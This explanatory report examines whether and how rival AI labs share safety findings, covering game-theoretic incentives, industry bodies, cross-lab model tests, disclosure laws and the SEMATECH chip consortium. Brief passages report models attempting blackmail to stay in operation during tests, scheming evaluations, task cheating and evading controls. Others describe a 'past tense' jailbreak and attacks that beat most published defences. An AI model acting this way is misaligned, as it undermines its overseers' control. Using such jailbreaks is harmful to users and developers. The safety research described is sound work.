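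None of these accounts covers Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) or the Chinese labs, whose rules could be quite different. xAI shows no sign of having a meaningful safety team, so it may have little to withhold. The nearest evidence for Meta concerns research on social media users. A senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury that Meta should not release such research because people might misinterpret and misrepresent it, which he said he had seen happen after a famous leak (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*).

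Premise 2, that labs withhold a substantial part of their results, therefore looks right for Google DeepMind's work on mitigations and probably for OpenAI's product safeguards. It is plausible but less well supported for Anthropic, and it is an open question for the rest.

### Would private sharing remove the motive?

A lab that doesn't publish a finding could still share it with rival labs under a confidentiality agreement. Whether this would help depends on why the lab didn't publish it.

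Lack of time is probably the most common reason labs don't publish safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that most unpublished safety work stays unpublished because publishing takes effort and many of the results are modest. Sharing results privately would remove most of that effort, since a researcher at another lab can use a two-page memo with no introduction or literature review. Someone would still have to remove product secrets first.

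Results that are too small or too negative for a paper are also good candidates for a confidential exchange, which doesn't require novelty. Much safety engineering adapts a known method to one system, and the people doing it may see nothing new enough to publish. The receiving lab would have to do the sorting, since a lab that gets 500 memos a year needs some way to find the three that bear on its next experiment.

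Private sharing does not help when a lab withholds a finding to protect its commercial lead, because its rivals are the readers it wants to keep the finding from. Safety research can improve a product. For example, a method that stops a coding model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful, and better ways of supervising models can make them more capable. A lab may also expect stricter regulation and want to be the first to comply. The lab therefore has to get something in return for sharing such findings.

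Reputation is an easier problem. A lab may not want to announce a danger it can't yet fix, or a safeguard that works but costs too much to use, since critics would ask why the lab isn't using it. When Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, one commenter on the essay said that many news articles had vilified the model, and thought the company was being punished for openness. Other commenters disputed how Anthropic had presented the behaviour. Sharing such results only with rivals, under a confidentiality agreement, would avoid bad press unless the results leaked. The essay's author expects legal and communications staff to approve this more readily than publication.

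Private sharing does little to reduce legal exposure. A memo about a failed safeguard could help a plaintiff show what a company knew, and sending it to four competitors creates four more copies. Labs have reason to consider this risk. Eight US state attorneys general have sued OpenAI, and Neely reads their complaint as alleging that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company. Neither suit is evidence that any lab has withheld research because it feared legal consequences. Labs may also worry that antitrust law forbids some exchanges between competitors.

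Secrecy has legal risks of its own. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could cut a car's engine and disable its airbags, but waited about ten years to recall the cars. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that the company paid $625 million in compensation for 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government.

Some findings would help attackers, and sharing them privately is only as safe as the least careful recipient. Models may also learn to misbehave from training on text about misbehaving models. A confidential memo avoids this risk if labs keep it out of their training data.

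Private sharing would address the most common motives for withholding research, but not commercial lead or legal exposure. If the essay is right that lack of time and small results are the most common reasons, labs might be able to avoid a good deal of duplicated work without giving up valuable secrets. The proportions are still a guess, and staff may find it easier to say "we didn't have time" than "it would have helped a competitor".

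### Why self-driving car companies keep crash data

The self-driving car industry offers better evidence on commercial secrecy about safety. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people by video for 50 to 90 minutes each, six from the traditional car industry and six from specialised self-driving technology. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts and sorted the codes into themes. The paper describes all twelve as company employees, but its participant table lists three with academic affiliations, including a university professor.

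All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". The companies can see each other's cars on the road, so they know they are repeating work, but they can't get the data any other way. Because they repeat it knowingly, this isn't duplication in the strict sense.

Sandhaus and colleagues had expected technical and privacy obstacles from earlier literature, but their interviewees thought companies could overcome those. Most already blurred faces, for example. The bigger concern was how much a competitor could learn from the data. A crash dataset can reveal:

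- what the company counts as dangerous (one team had learned to search for a person lying on the ground, as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist)
- how its sensors and machine-learning systems work, including prototypes it hasn't released
- where its cars fail
- who might be legally liable for a crash.

The interviewees also saw safety knowledge as something their companies had paid for and could compete on. Finding the few dangerous moments in a large amount of driving data takes a lot of labour, and one company had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling data. Several thought their company was ahead in some part of this work, and one said everybody hopes to have the only dataset with the secret information in it.

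They were more hopeful about what they called "untrusted collaborations". In one version, each company trains a common model on its own data and passes on the improved model, so the data never leaves the company. Several also said they would be more willing to share with academics, which would bring some prestige and give competitors less direct help.

The sample is small, and the researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts, which may have favoured people more willing to talk. Sandhaus and colleagues also note that the interviews reflect a Western view and that they didn't observe the work itself. Most interviewees were engineers and researchers, who can describe the culture of secrecy but may not know their executives' reasons for it.

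*On closed-door AI safety research* treats the study as a precedent for AI labs. The comparison is useful for the commercial motive, but the two industries differ in other ways. A crash record is raw data that reveals design choices, whereas an AI lab can write a memo that reports that a method failed above a certain model size and leaves out nearly everything else. Self-driving companies have to demonstrate safety before they can put cars on the road, so safety is a large part of what they compete on. AI labs have mostly been able to release models without passing a comparable test. They also already publish a good deal of safety research, while the car companies shared little. These three differences suggest that AI labs should find sharing easier. However, sharing can also be riskier for them, because some AI safety findings would help an attacker and a record of a near-crash usually wouldn't.

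### The free-rider problem in numbers

Even if two labs would both gain from an exchange, each may prefer to receive without giving. Suppose each lab has one finding, and sharing a finding leaves the giver 1 unit worse off and the receiver 3 units better off.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| **Lab A withholds** | A gains 3, B loses 1 | Neither gains |

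If B shares, A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 1 by sharing. A gains 1 more unit by withholding in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0.

The numbers are invented, but the giver's loss of 1 comes mostly from helping a competitor. In the case of the failed training method, Lab A has already written the memo, so sending it takes almost no work, but it would save each rival 18 person-months that the rival could spend catching up. Suppose the work of sharing counts as 0.1 and the giver loses 30% of whatever its rival gains. The giver's loss is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. If the giver lost 100%, as it would if the labs were competing for a fixed prize, its loss would be 3.1 and the exchange would leave both labs worse off. Findings about rare catastrophic failures should be easier to trade than findings that make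 a coding product more reliable, because the giver loses a smaller share of what its rival gains.

#### Repeated dealing

Labs produce findings all the time, so a lab that withholds today may get nothing tomorrow. Suppose each lab shares until it catches the other withholding, then stops for good. If the chance of another round is always *q*, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *q*). A lab that keeps sharing gets 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *q*), while a lab that withholds at once gets 3 and then nothing. Sharing is better when *q* is above one third.

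This assumes that a lab always notices when the other withholds. In practice it would often have no idea, because it can't miss a memo it never knew existed. If a lab notices only with probability *p* in each round, sharing pays when *q* is above 1/(1 + 2*p*):

| Chance of noticing, per round | Chance of another round needed for sharing to pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 67% |
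| 10% | 83% |

A lab might later learn what a rival withheld from a paper, a system card or a new employee who used to work there. Anything that makes this more likely, such as an auditor with access to both labs' project lists, would make cooperation easier to sustain. Cooperation is harder to sustain when a lab expects the race to end soon, because a lab that thinks it will be far ahead within a year has little to gain from future sharing.

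#### Give-to-get rules

The labs could also deposit their findings with a trusted third party that releases them only to labs that have contributed. A lab that withholds then gets 0 instead of 3, while each lab gets 2 if both share. Neither has to catch the other cheating, because a lab must deposit its own findings to get access.

If a lab can get a finding worth 3 by depositing a trivial memo that takes no effort to write, both labs will deposit trivial memos and the exchange will be worthless. The intermediary would have to judge each deposit's value, perhaps by asking recipients afterwards and adjusting each lab's access in the next round. A lab could still hand over its mediocre findings and keep the best ones, but that might be good enough for avoiding duplication, since the memo about a failed method is something a lab could give away.

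#### Buyers who reward safety

Customers could encourage sharing by paying for it. If they paid each lab an extra 1.5 units for sharing, each would gain 0.5 even when the other gave nothing back, so both would share. But paying for the safest model discourages sharing, because a lab known as the only safe one would lose part of its advantage each time it helped a rival.

A commenter on the essay doubted that customers would pay for lower catastrophic risk. A business cares whether a model leaks its data or breaks its software, but the risk of a global catastrophe falls on everyone, whichever lab the business buys from. Suppose that choosing the safer lab lowers the world's expected losses by $1 million, and that the business would bear one ten-thousandth of those losses. The choice is then worth $100 to the business, so it won't pay an extra $1,000, even though the world would gain $999,000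 on net.

The commenter also argued that a customer who did care about everyone's safety would have reason to reward a lab for publishing its research as well as for doing it, since publication makes other labs' models safer too. If that is right, customers give labs little reason either to share or to withhold findings about catastrophic risk.

The essay's author replied that the two kinds of risk overlap. A model that diverts a customer's computing power to unauthorised tasks costs that customer money, and the same behaviour may be a sign of a much larger danger. The commenter agreed. Customers may therefore pay for some research that also reduces catastrophic risk, but a lab can use that research to win business, which makes it harder to share.

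The table also leaves out the labs' own concern for safety. Its payoffs imply that they would share nothing, yet they publish a lot. Publishing brings credit and helps build a reputation, and some people at the labs want rivals' models to be safe. If a lab loses 1 by giving away a finding and its rival gains 3, sharing is worthwhile even with nothing in return, as long as the lab values a rival's gain more than a third as much as its own. The policy that the Anthropic employee described in 2023 would make sense for such a lab.

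*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that governments could give tax breaks to labs that publish safety research which improves results on independent tests. It also considers a legal duty to publish, but warns that labs might then relabel safety research as capabilities research or do less safety research.

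## How rival labs share safety findings today

Besides publishing, the most formal way for labs to share safety findings with each other is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that launched in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information through it, but xAI, Mistral and the Chinese labs do not.

The Forum had a mandate from the start to build secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. It began with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. In March 2025 all the members signed a broader agreement, after about a year in which their experts and lawyers worked out what it should cover. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing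 Agreement*, members may share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can tell each other who the attackers may be and how they operate.
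- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and recipients may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including model evaluations, safeguards and safety research.

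### What the Forum's members get from it

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, questions that a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. With a common dataset, six companies don't each have to write their own, which is probably the clearest saving of research effort the Forum has reported.

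Warnings can also save effort. Suppose one company's testers need 20 person-days to find a jailbreak, and five other companies that receive a description each need two to check their own models. If all five would otherwise have found the jailbreak themselves, they save 90 person-days in total. If none of them would have looked for it, they spend ten extra person-days in total and get safer models. Either way, each company still has to fix its own model.

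The three categories cover research methods and failed experiments much less well. In the invented case above, Lab A could perhaps report its model's planting of trivial bugs as a capability of concern. But Lab B needs to know that the training method fails above a certain model size, and none of the categories clearly covers that. The "enhanced safety protocols" in the progress update might include some methods, but the Forum hasn't described them.

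The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It wants to connect the teams working on a particular risk, and it warns that a vague mandate can bury members in "low-value noise". A narrow scope makes sense for an urgent threat, where a useful warning could get lost among hundreds of memos, but it does little to help a researcher find out whether a rival has already tried an idea.

Outsiders can't check how well the arrangement works, even for warnings. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no examples and doesn't say how many items were shared. Since sharing is voluntary, one or two companies could be supplying most of the material. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* said that some industry bodies are powerful and independent while others are mostly good publicity, and had no idea which kind the Forum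 is.

Legal risk makes some secrecy unavoidable, but the Forum could publish how many items members shared in each category, how many companies contributed, and how often recipients changed something as a result, without revealing any jailbreaks. To measure how much research this sharing saves, it would also have to ask recipients whether they had dropped or shortened a project.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier labs. More companies would then receive warnings, but the kind of information shared would stay the same.

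### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests, and both published their results in August.

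OpenAI (2025) used its internal tests with few changes and compared the Claude models with its own:

| Area | What OpenAI checked | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its built-in or developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Slightly better than o3 at resisting such conflicts, and further ahead of the other OpenAI models |
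| Jailbreaks | Whether disguised requests get past the model's training | Less well than o3 and o4-mini overall, though grading errors explained most of the gap in one test |
| Hallucination | Whether the model makes up facts | Refused up to 70% of the questions, and had low accuracy on those they answered |
| Scheming | Whether the model acts deceptively in test scenarios | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

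Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, describes how AI agents generated thousands of interactions, researchers built scenarios by hand, and an automated investigator examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with tasks such as making drugs or planning terrorist attacks, often after only a direct request. o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. All the models would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a scenario gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

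### What each lab learned from the other

Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what OpenAI already believed. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities", and that it had seen similar strengths in its reasoning models. The new part was a set of scenarios on subjects OpenAI's own tests didn't prioritise, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and spirituality and gratitude.

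OpenAI also found that an automated grader in its own tests often marked a response as a failure when the model politely deflected a harmful request instead of bluntly refusing it. The error affected every model but was more common with the Claude models. A lab that tests only its own models might miss such a problem, because those models may refuse in the way its grader is set up to recognize.

OpenAI's tests identified specific weaknesses for Anthropic to work on. The Claude models were most vulnerable to a "past tense" jailbreak, which rephrases a harmful request as a question about how people did it in the past. OpenAI also highlighted how often the models refused to answer factual questions. Anthropic may have known about some of this already, so the results don't show how much its own tests had missed.

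The exercise was closer to replication than to a division of labour. Each lab ran tests it already had, so neither avoided much work at the time. But each lab got an independent check from people who had written their own code. A lab that adopts the other's scenarios can also avoid having to invent them.

Neither set of results ranks the models fairly. Human testers had written some of OpenAI's multi-turn attacks against particular OpenAI models, so the same attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score results, which could introduce bias, and it ran most of its tests in a software setup that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practices. A company testing a rival's model also lacks the experience to know which tests are likely to expose its weaknesses. Anthropic noted in a 2026 audit of several models that failure rates might differ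 partly because its researchers hadn't found the version of a scenario most likely to make a given model fail.

Cross-testing also depends on access that a rival can withdraw. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools for allegedly breaking its terms of service by using Claude in building new GPT models.

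The two labs called the exercise a pilot. Later public tests of rivals' models seem to have been mostly one-sided, with a lab running its tests through the interface customers use. For example, when Anthropic released Petri, its automated auditing tool, in October 2025, it reported a first trial on 14 models from several developers. A lab can run one-sided tests without the other company's agreement, but it can't ask that company to switch off safeguards or explain an odd result.

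### Joint papers and shared tools

Researchers at rival labs sometimes write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from outside the labs. They argue that reading a model's chain of thought is a promising way to catch misbehaviour, and that developers should take care to preserve it. This is a position paper, so it gives the labs a common research question without dividing the experiments among them.

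*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, comes closer to reducing duplicated work. It reports attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. The attacks defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Any lab considering one of these defences can now start from its known weakness.

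It was easier to publish than Lab A's memo, though, because the methods were already public and no company had to reveal a product secret or a failed internal project. Personal connections may also have helped, since Nasr and Carlini had both worked at Google DeepMind before moving to different labs.

Shared tools can save effort repeatedly because each developer who builds on them starts with code that someone else has already debugged. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri as an open-source framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Petri runs on Inspect, free testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind's Gram builds on Petri.

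In the cross-test, OpenAI found Anthropic's models fairly easy to test but thought that more standard testing software would make future exercises easier. However, a common tool, like the common measure in the sparse autoencoder work, can cause every lab to miss the same problems.

### Grants that several labs pay for

Labs also pool money for outside researchers. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through the Forum, with philanthropic partners and more than $10 million. The fund's first priority was better ways to test models for dangerous abilities. Later calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

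The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among its first backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution in early 2026, when the project's total funding passed £27 million. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. The subjects include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, which a product-focused lab may be slow to fund alone.

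The two funds total roughly $45 million, much less than the cost of training one frontier model. Still, pooling money lets several companies support one theoretical project instead of each paying for its own, and when grantees publish, all the labs can read the results.

The funds don't give grantees access to the labs' unpublished results, so grantees may still repeat that work. A fund could reduce this risk by asking each contributing lab, in confidence, whether it knows of a reason not to proceed with a project. The lab would only have to answer yes or no.

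### Disclosure required by law

California and the European Union require some disclosure, and rivals can read part of it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security.

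California requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and to send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on the incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A lab could learn from such a report that models elsewhere had evaded their developers' controls, but the report might not contain enough detail to help the lab prevent the same thing.

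Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also send the office a detailed report on each such model, but they publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may end up with the best view of how much the signatories' safety work overlaps, but it has to protect their confidential information, so it can't simply pass one company's methods to another.

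Disclosure rules mostly cover released models and incidents. Neither law requires a developer to describe a safety method that it tried and dropped. The Forum distinguishes incident reporting, in which companies notify an authority after the fact, from information sharing, which goes in several directions and can include near-misses. It also warns that companies will voluntarily share less if sharing triggers a duty to report.

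### Where Lab A could send its memo

Lab A's two-page memo about the failed training method is a simple test of these channels, because Lab B and Lab C would both benefit from reading it.

| Channel | What passes through it | Who receives it | Would it carry the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, attacks, dangerous abilities | The six members | Perhaps the planted bugs, probably not the method |
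| Cross-tests | Results on released models, test scenarios | The other lab, then the public | No, the method never reached a released model |
| Joint papers | Results that several employers will let staff publish | Everyone | Only if someone turns it into a paper |
| Released tools | Code and test scenarios | Everyone | No, though a tool might expose the planted bugs sooner |
| Pooled grants | Outsiders' published research | Everyone | No |
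| Required public reports | Risks and safeguards of released models | Everyone | No |
| Required incident reports | Serious incidents | Governments | No |

Lab A could also post the memo on its own blog, if it has one and somebody finds the time.

The Forum would need the smallest change to carry such memos privately. It already has confidentiality rules, a secure system and legal approval for exchanges between six of the companies most likely to repeat each other's work. Its permitted uses include safety research, but it lacks a fourth category for methods that a member has tried and abandoned. The members' lawyers would have to approve the new category, and members would still need a reason to contribute.

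### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second industry body. The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He called for an American organisation to test the most capable models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision.

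Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, funded mostly by AI companies. It would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and labs would at first submit those models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

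Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea, as did the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a stricter approach, with a federal agency able to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

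At first the government seemed likely to take part. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA three days after the essay appeared. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

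On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety. Its policy chief said the talks had been going on for several weeks and that the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

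As 李 describes the plan, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certify independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group was also considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom nobody had yet approached.

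### Who objects to the authority

Smaller developers fear that the largest labs would write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have a similar worry. The working group did not expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

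Other critics doubt that self-regulation will achieve much. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that the companies hadn't said what enforcement powers the authority would have. 李 also reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation. This objection has some weight because the Forum's own results can't be verified.

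As of late September, the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its membership, its powers and its relationship with the government's testers were still undecided.

### Common standards would save only some of the work

A common standard specifies what labs must test or report, but not how to build a model that passes. In his essay, for instance, Hassabis proposes tests for signs of deception and asks labs to put enough resources into safety research, but he includes no plan for pooling that research.

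Suppose three labs each spend 10 units of work building a test for deception and 50 units finding a training method that lets their models pass it honestly. Working separately, they spend 180 units. If a standards body builds one test for 10 units and each lab spends one unit adapting its software, the total falls by about 9%, to 163. Nearly all the remaining work is the search for a training method, which the labs still do separately.

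The standard could even increase duplication. If all three labs must meet the same requirement by the same date, they will probably start similar projects at about the same time, and each will have a commercial reason to finish first. Without the standard, one of them might have worked on something else.

On the other hand, shared definitions would make results easier to compare. If labs all report safety incidents in the same format, a reader can tell whether two of them had the same problem. The authority could then pass a summary to the other labs, much as the Forum already passes on warnings. The reported plan covers how developers would report incidents but not whether their rivals would see the reports.

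An authority that tested models itself could learn more. If it saw three labs fail the same test for similar reasons, it could tell them so without revealing which company had tried what. It would then be a trusted intermediary, a third party that receives confidential material from several companies and passes on only what their rules allow. However, labs might be more guarded with an authority that could also delay a release if they admitted a failure.

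### Shared alerts under the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's November 2026 article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

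Google and Meta did not sign the Call. The three signatories named above can already exchange warnings with both companies through the Forum, so the Call adds little to their contact with their closest rivals. It could bring governments and companies outside the Forum into the exchange of alerts. But it sets no deadline, so a company could keep its promise and still send an alert after the others had run into the same problem. The alerts would also be warnings about serious incidents, so Lab A's memo would still not be shared.

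## Joint research in the semiconductor industry

American chip makers began pooling some of their research in 1987. Their collaboration is still the best-known precedent for joint research by rival AI labs. The companies meant to share only precompetitive research. Research is precompetitive if every participant needs the results and none expects to win customers by being the only one to have them.

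Testing how often a new etching machine breaks down is precompetitive research. Chip makers all need the answer before they buy the machine, and hardly any customer will choose a chip because its maker knew the answer first. Developing a recipe that raises the share of working chips on each silicon wafer from 60% to 80% is not precompetitive, even though every chip maker needs one, because a firm that has it alone makes each working chip for 25% less than before and can undercut the others.

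Rivals can share ordinary factory work, such as testing an etching machine, so the common practice of calling research precompetitive if it is far from a finished product can mislead. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) does cite earlier work for the view that rivals collaborate more readily on research near the basic end, where no partner gains an immediate advantage.

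### How SEMATECH worked

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalls in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that Japanese plants with the same equipment produced two to three times as many wafers in the same time. American firms designed good chips but had fallen behind in manufacturing them.

In August 1987, fourteen US companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists the founding members as AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of the country's chip-making capacity. A 1984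 statute had already eased the antitrust rules for joint research.

SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. Its members paid half and the Defense Department paid the rest. Each member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and had to give two years' notice before leaving. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members could still do any research on their own.

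The members also lent staff. About 220 of the 400 technical employees at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, came from member companies for 6 to 30 months, then returned to their companies with what they had learned. A company might hesitate to send its best engineers to work beside its competitors, so SEMATECH promised not to hire these engineers permanently without the company's consent. One firm screened seven applicants for each one it put forward. Executives later said that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily from person to person.

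### The quarrel over what to share

The members disagreed early about what SEMATECH should do. Intel wanted it to manufacture a simple part, such as a memory chip, in large volumes, which the industry regarded as the only way to prove a new process. IBM opposed this, and Tech Monitor reported that IBM prevailed and SEMATECH would manufacture only in low volumes. IBM and AT&T then each donated the design and technology of a memory chip.

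Moore says some members expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines and made little progress. It found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running at full volume, which is close to what Intel had argued.

The more lasting obstacle was that SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share process technologies that were critical to their success in the market. According to Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, this reluctance was the main reason SEMATECH turned in its second year to projects with the companies that supplied chip-making equipment and materials.

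GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) gives another explanation. An internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. Both explanations are plausible, and in both, every member needed better equipment, which none of them sold.

By 1991 outside projects, mainly contracts with suppliers, took about 48% of SEMATECH's budget. Suppliers also worried that their secrets would leak to competing suppliers, so most of the work moved to their own sites, and they generally kept the intellectual property. At first SEMATECH barred suppliers from selling equipment developed with its money to non-members for a year. It dropped this rule in 1991 because suppliers needed customers worldwide, including the members' Japanese competitors, but members kept the right to receive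 the equipment first.

After the turn to suppliers, members still discussed manufacturing problems and which attempted solutions had succeeded or failed. GAO reports that in many cases they discovered they had been protecting similar trade secrets. Moore says these conversations helped companies reduce duplication and avoid dead ends. The conversations were the chip makers' closest equivalent to circulating Lab A's memo about a failed training method, though nobody counted how many projects they made unnecessary.

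### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to estimate the effect on spending from the 1970 to 1993 accounts of 71 American firms whose main business was semiconductors. Only six of the 14 founding members were in the sample, because companies such as IBM and AT&T mainly sold other things. The other 65 firms formed the comparison group.

The economists considered two hypotheses. One was that SEMATECH committed its members to useful research that each would otherwise have left to the others, which should have raised their total research spending by at most 1% of sales. The other was that it let them share results that each would otherwise have paid for alone, which should have reduced their spending.

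To see how sharing could cut spending, suppose 14 firms each pay $7 million and the government matches them, for a joint budget of $196 million. Suppose also that each dollar of joint research is worth only as much to a member as 10 cents of its own research. Each firm then gets the equivalent of $19.6 million of its own research for $7 million, so it could cut its total research spending by $12.6 million and still learn as much. Without the government's contribution, each firm would save only $2.8 million.

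Members' research spending did not actually fall as a share of sales. It rose, but much less than that of the other firms:

| Average research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other firms | 7.4% | 11.3% |

New firms with higher research budgets might explain part of the increase among non-members. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past, and allowed for its age, its spending in the previous year and changes that affected the whole industry. By their main estimates, membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points, applied to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, comes to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending Irwin and Klenow would have expected from all the firms in the sample.

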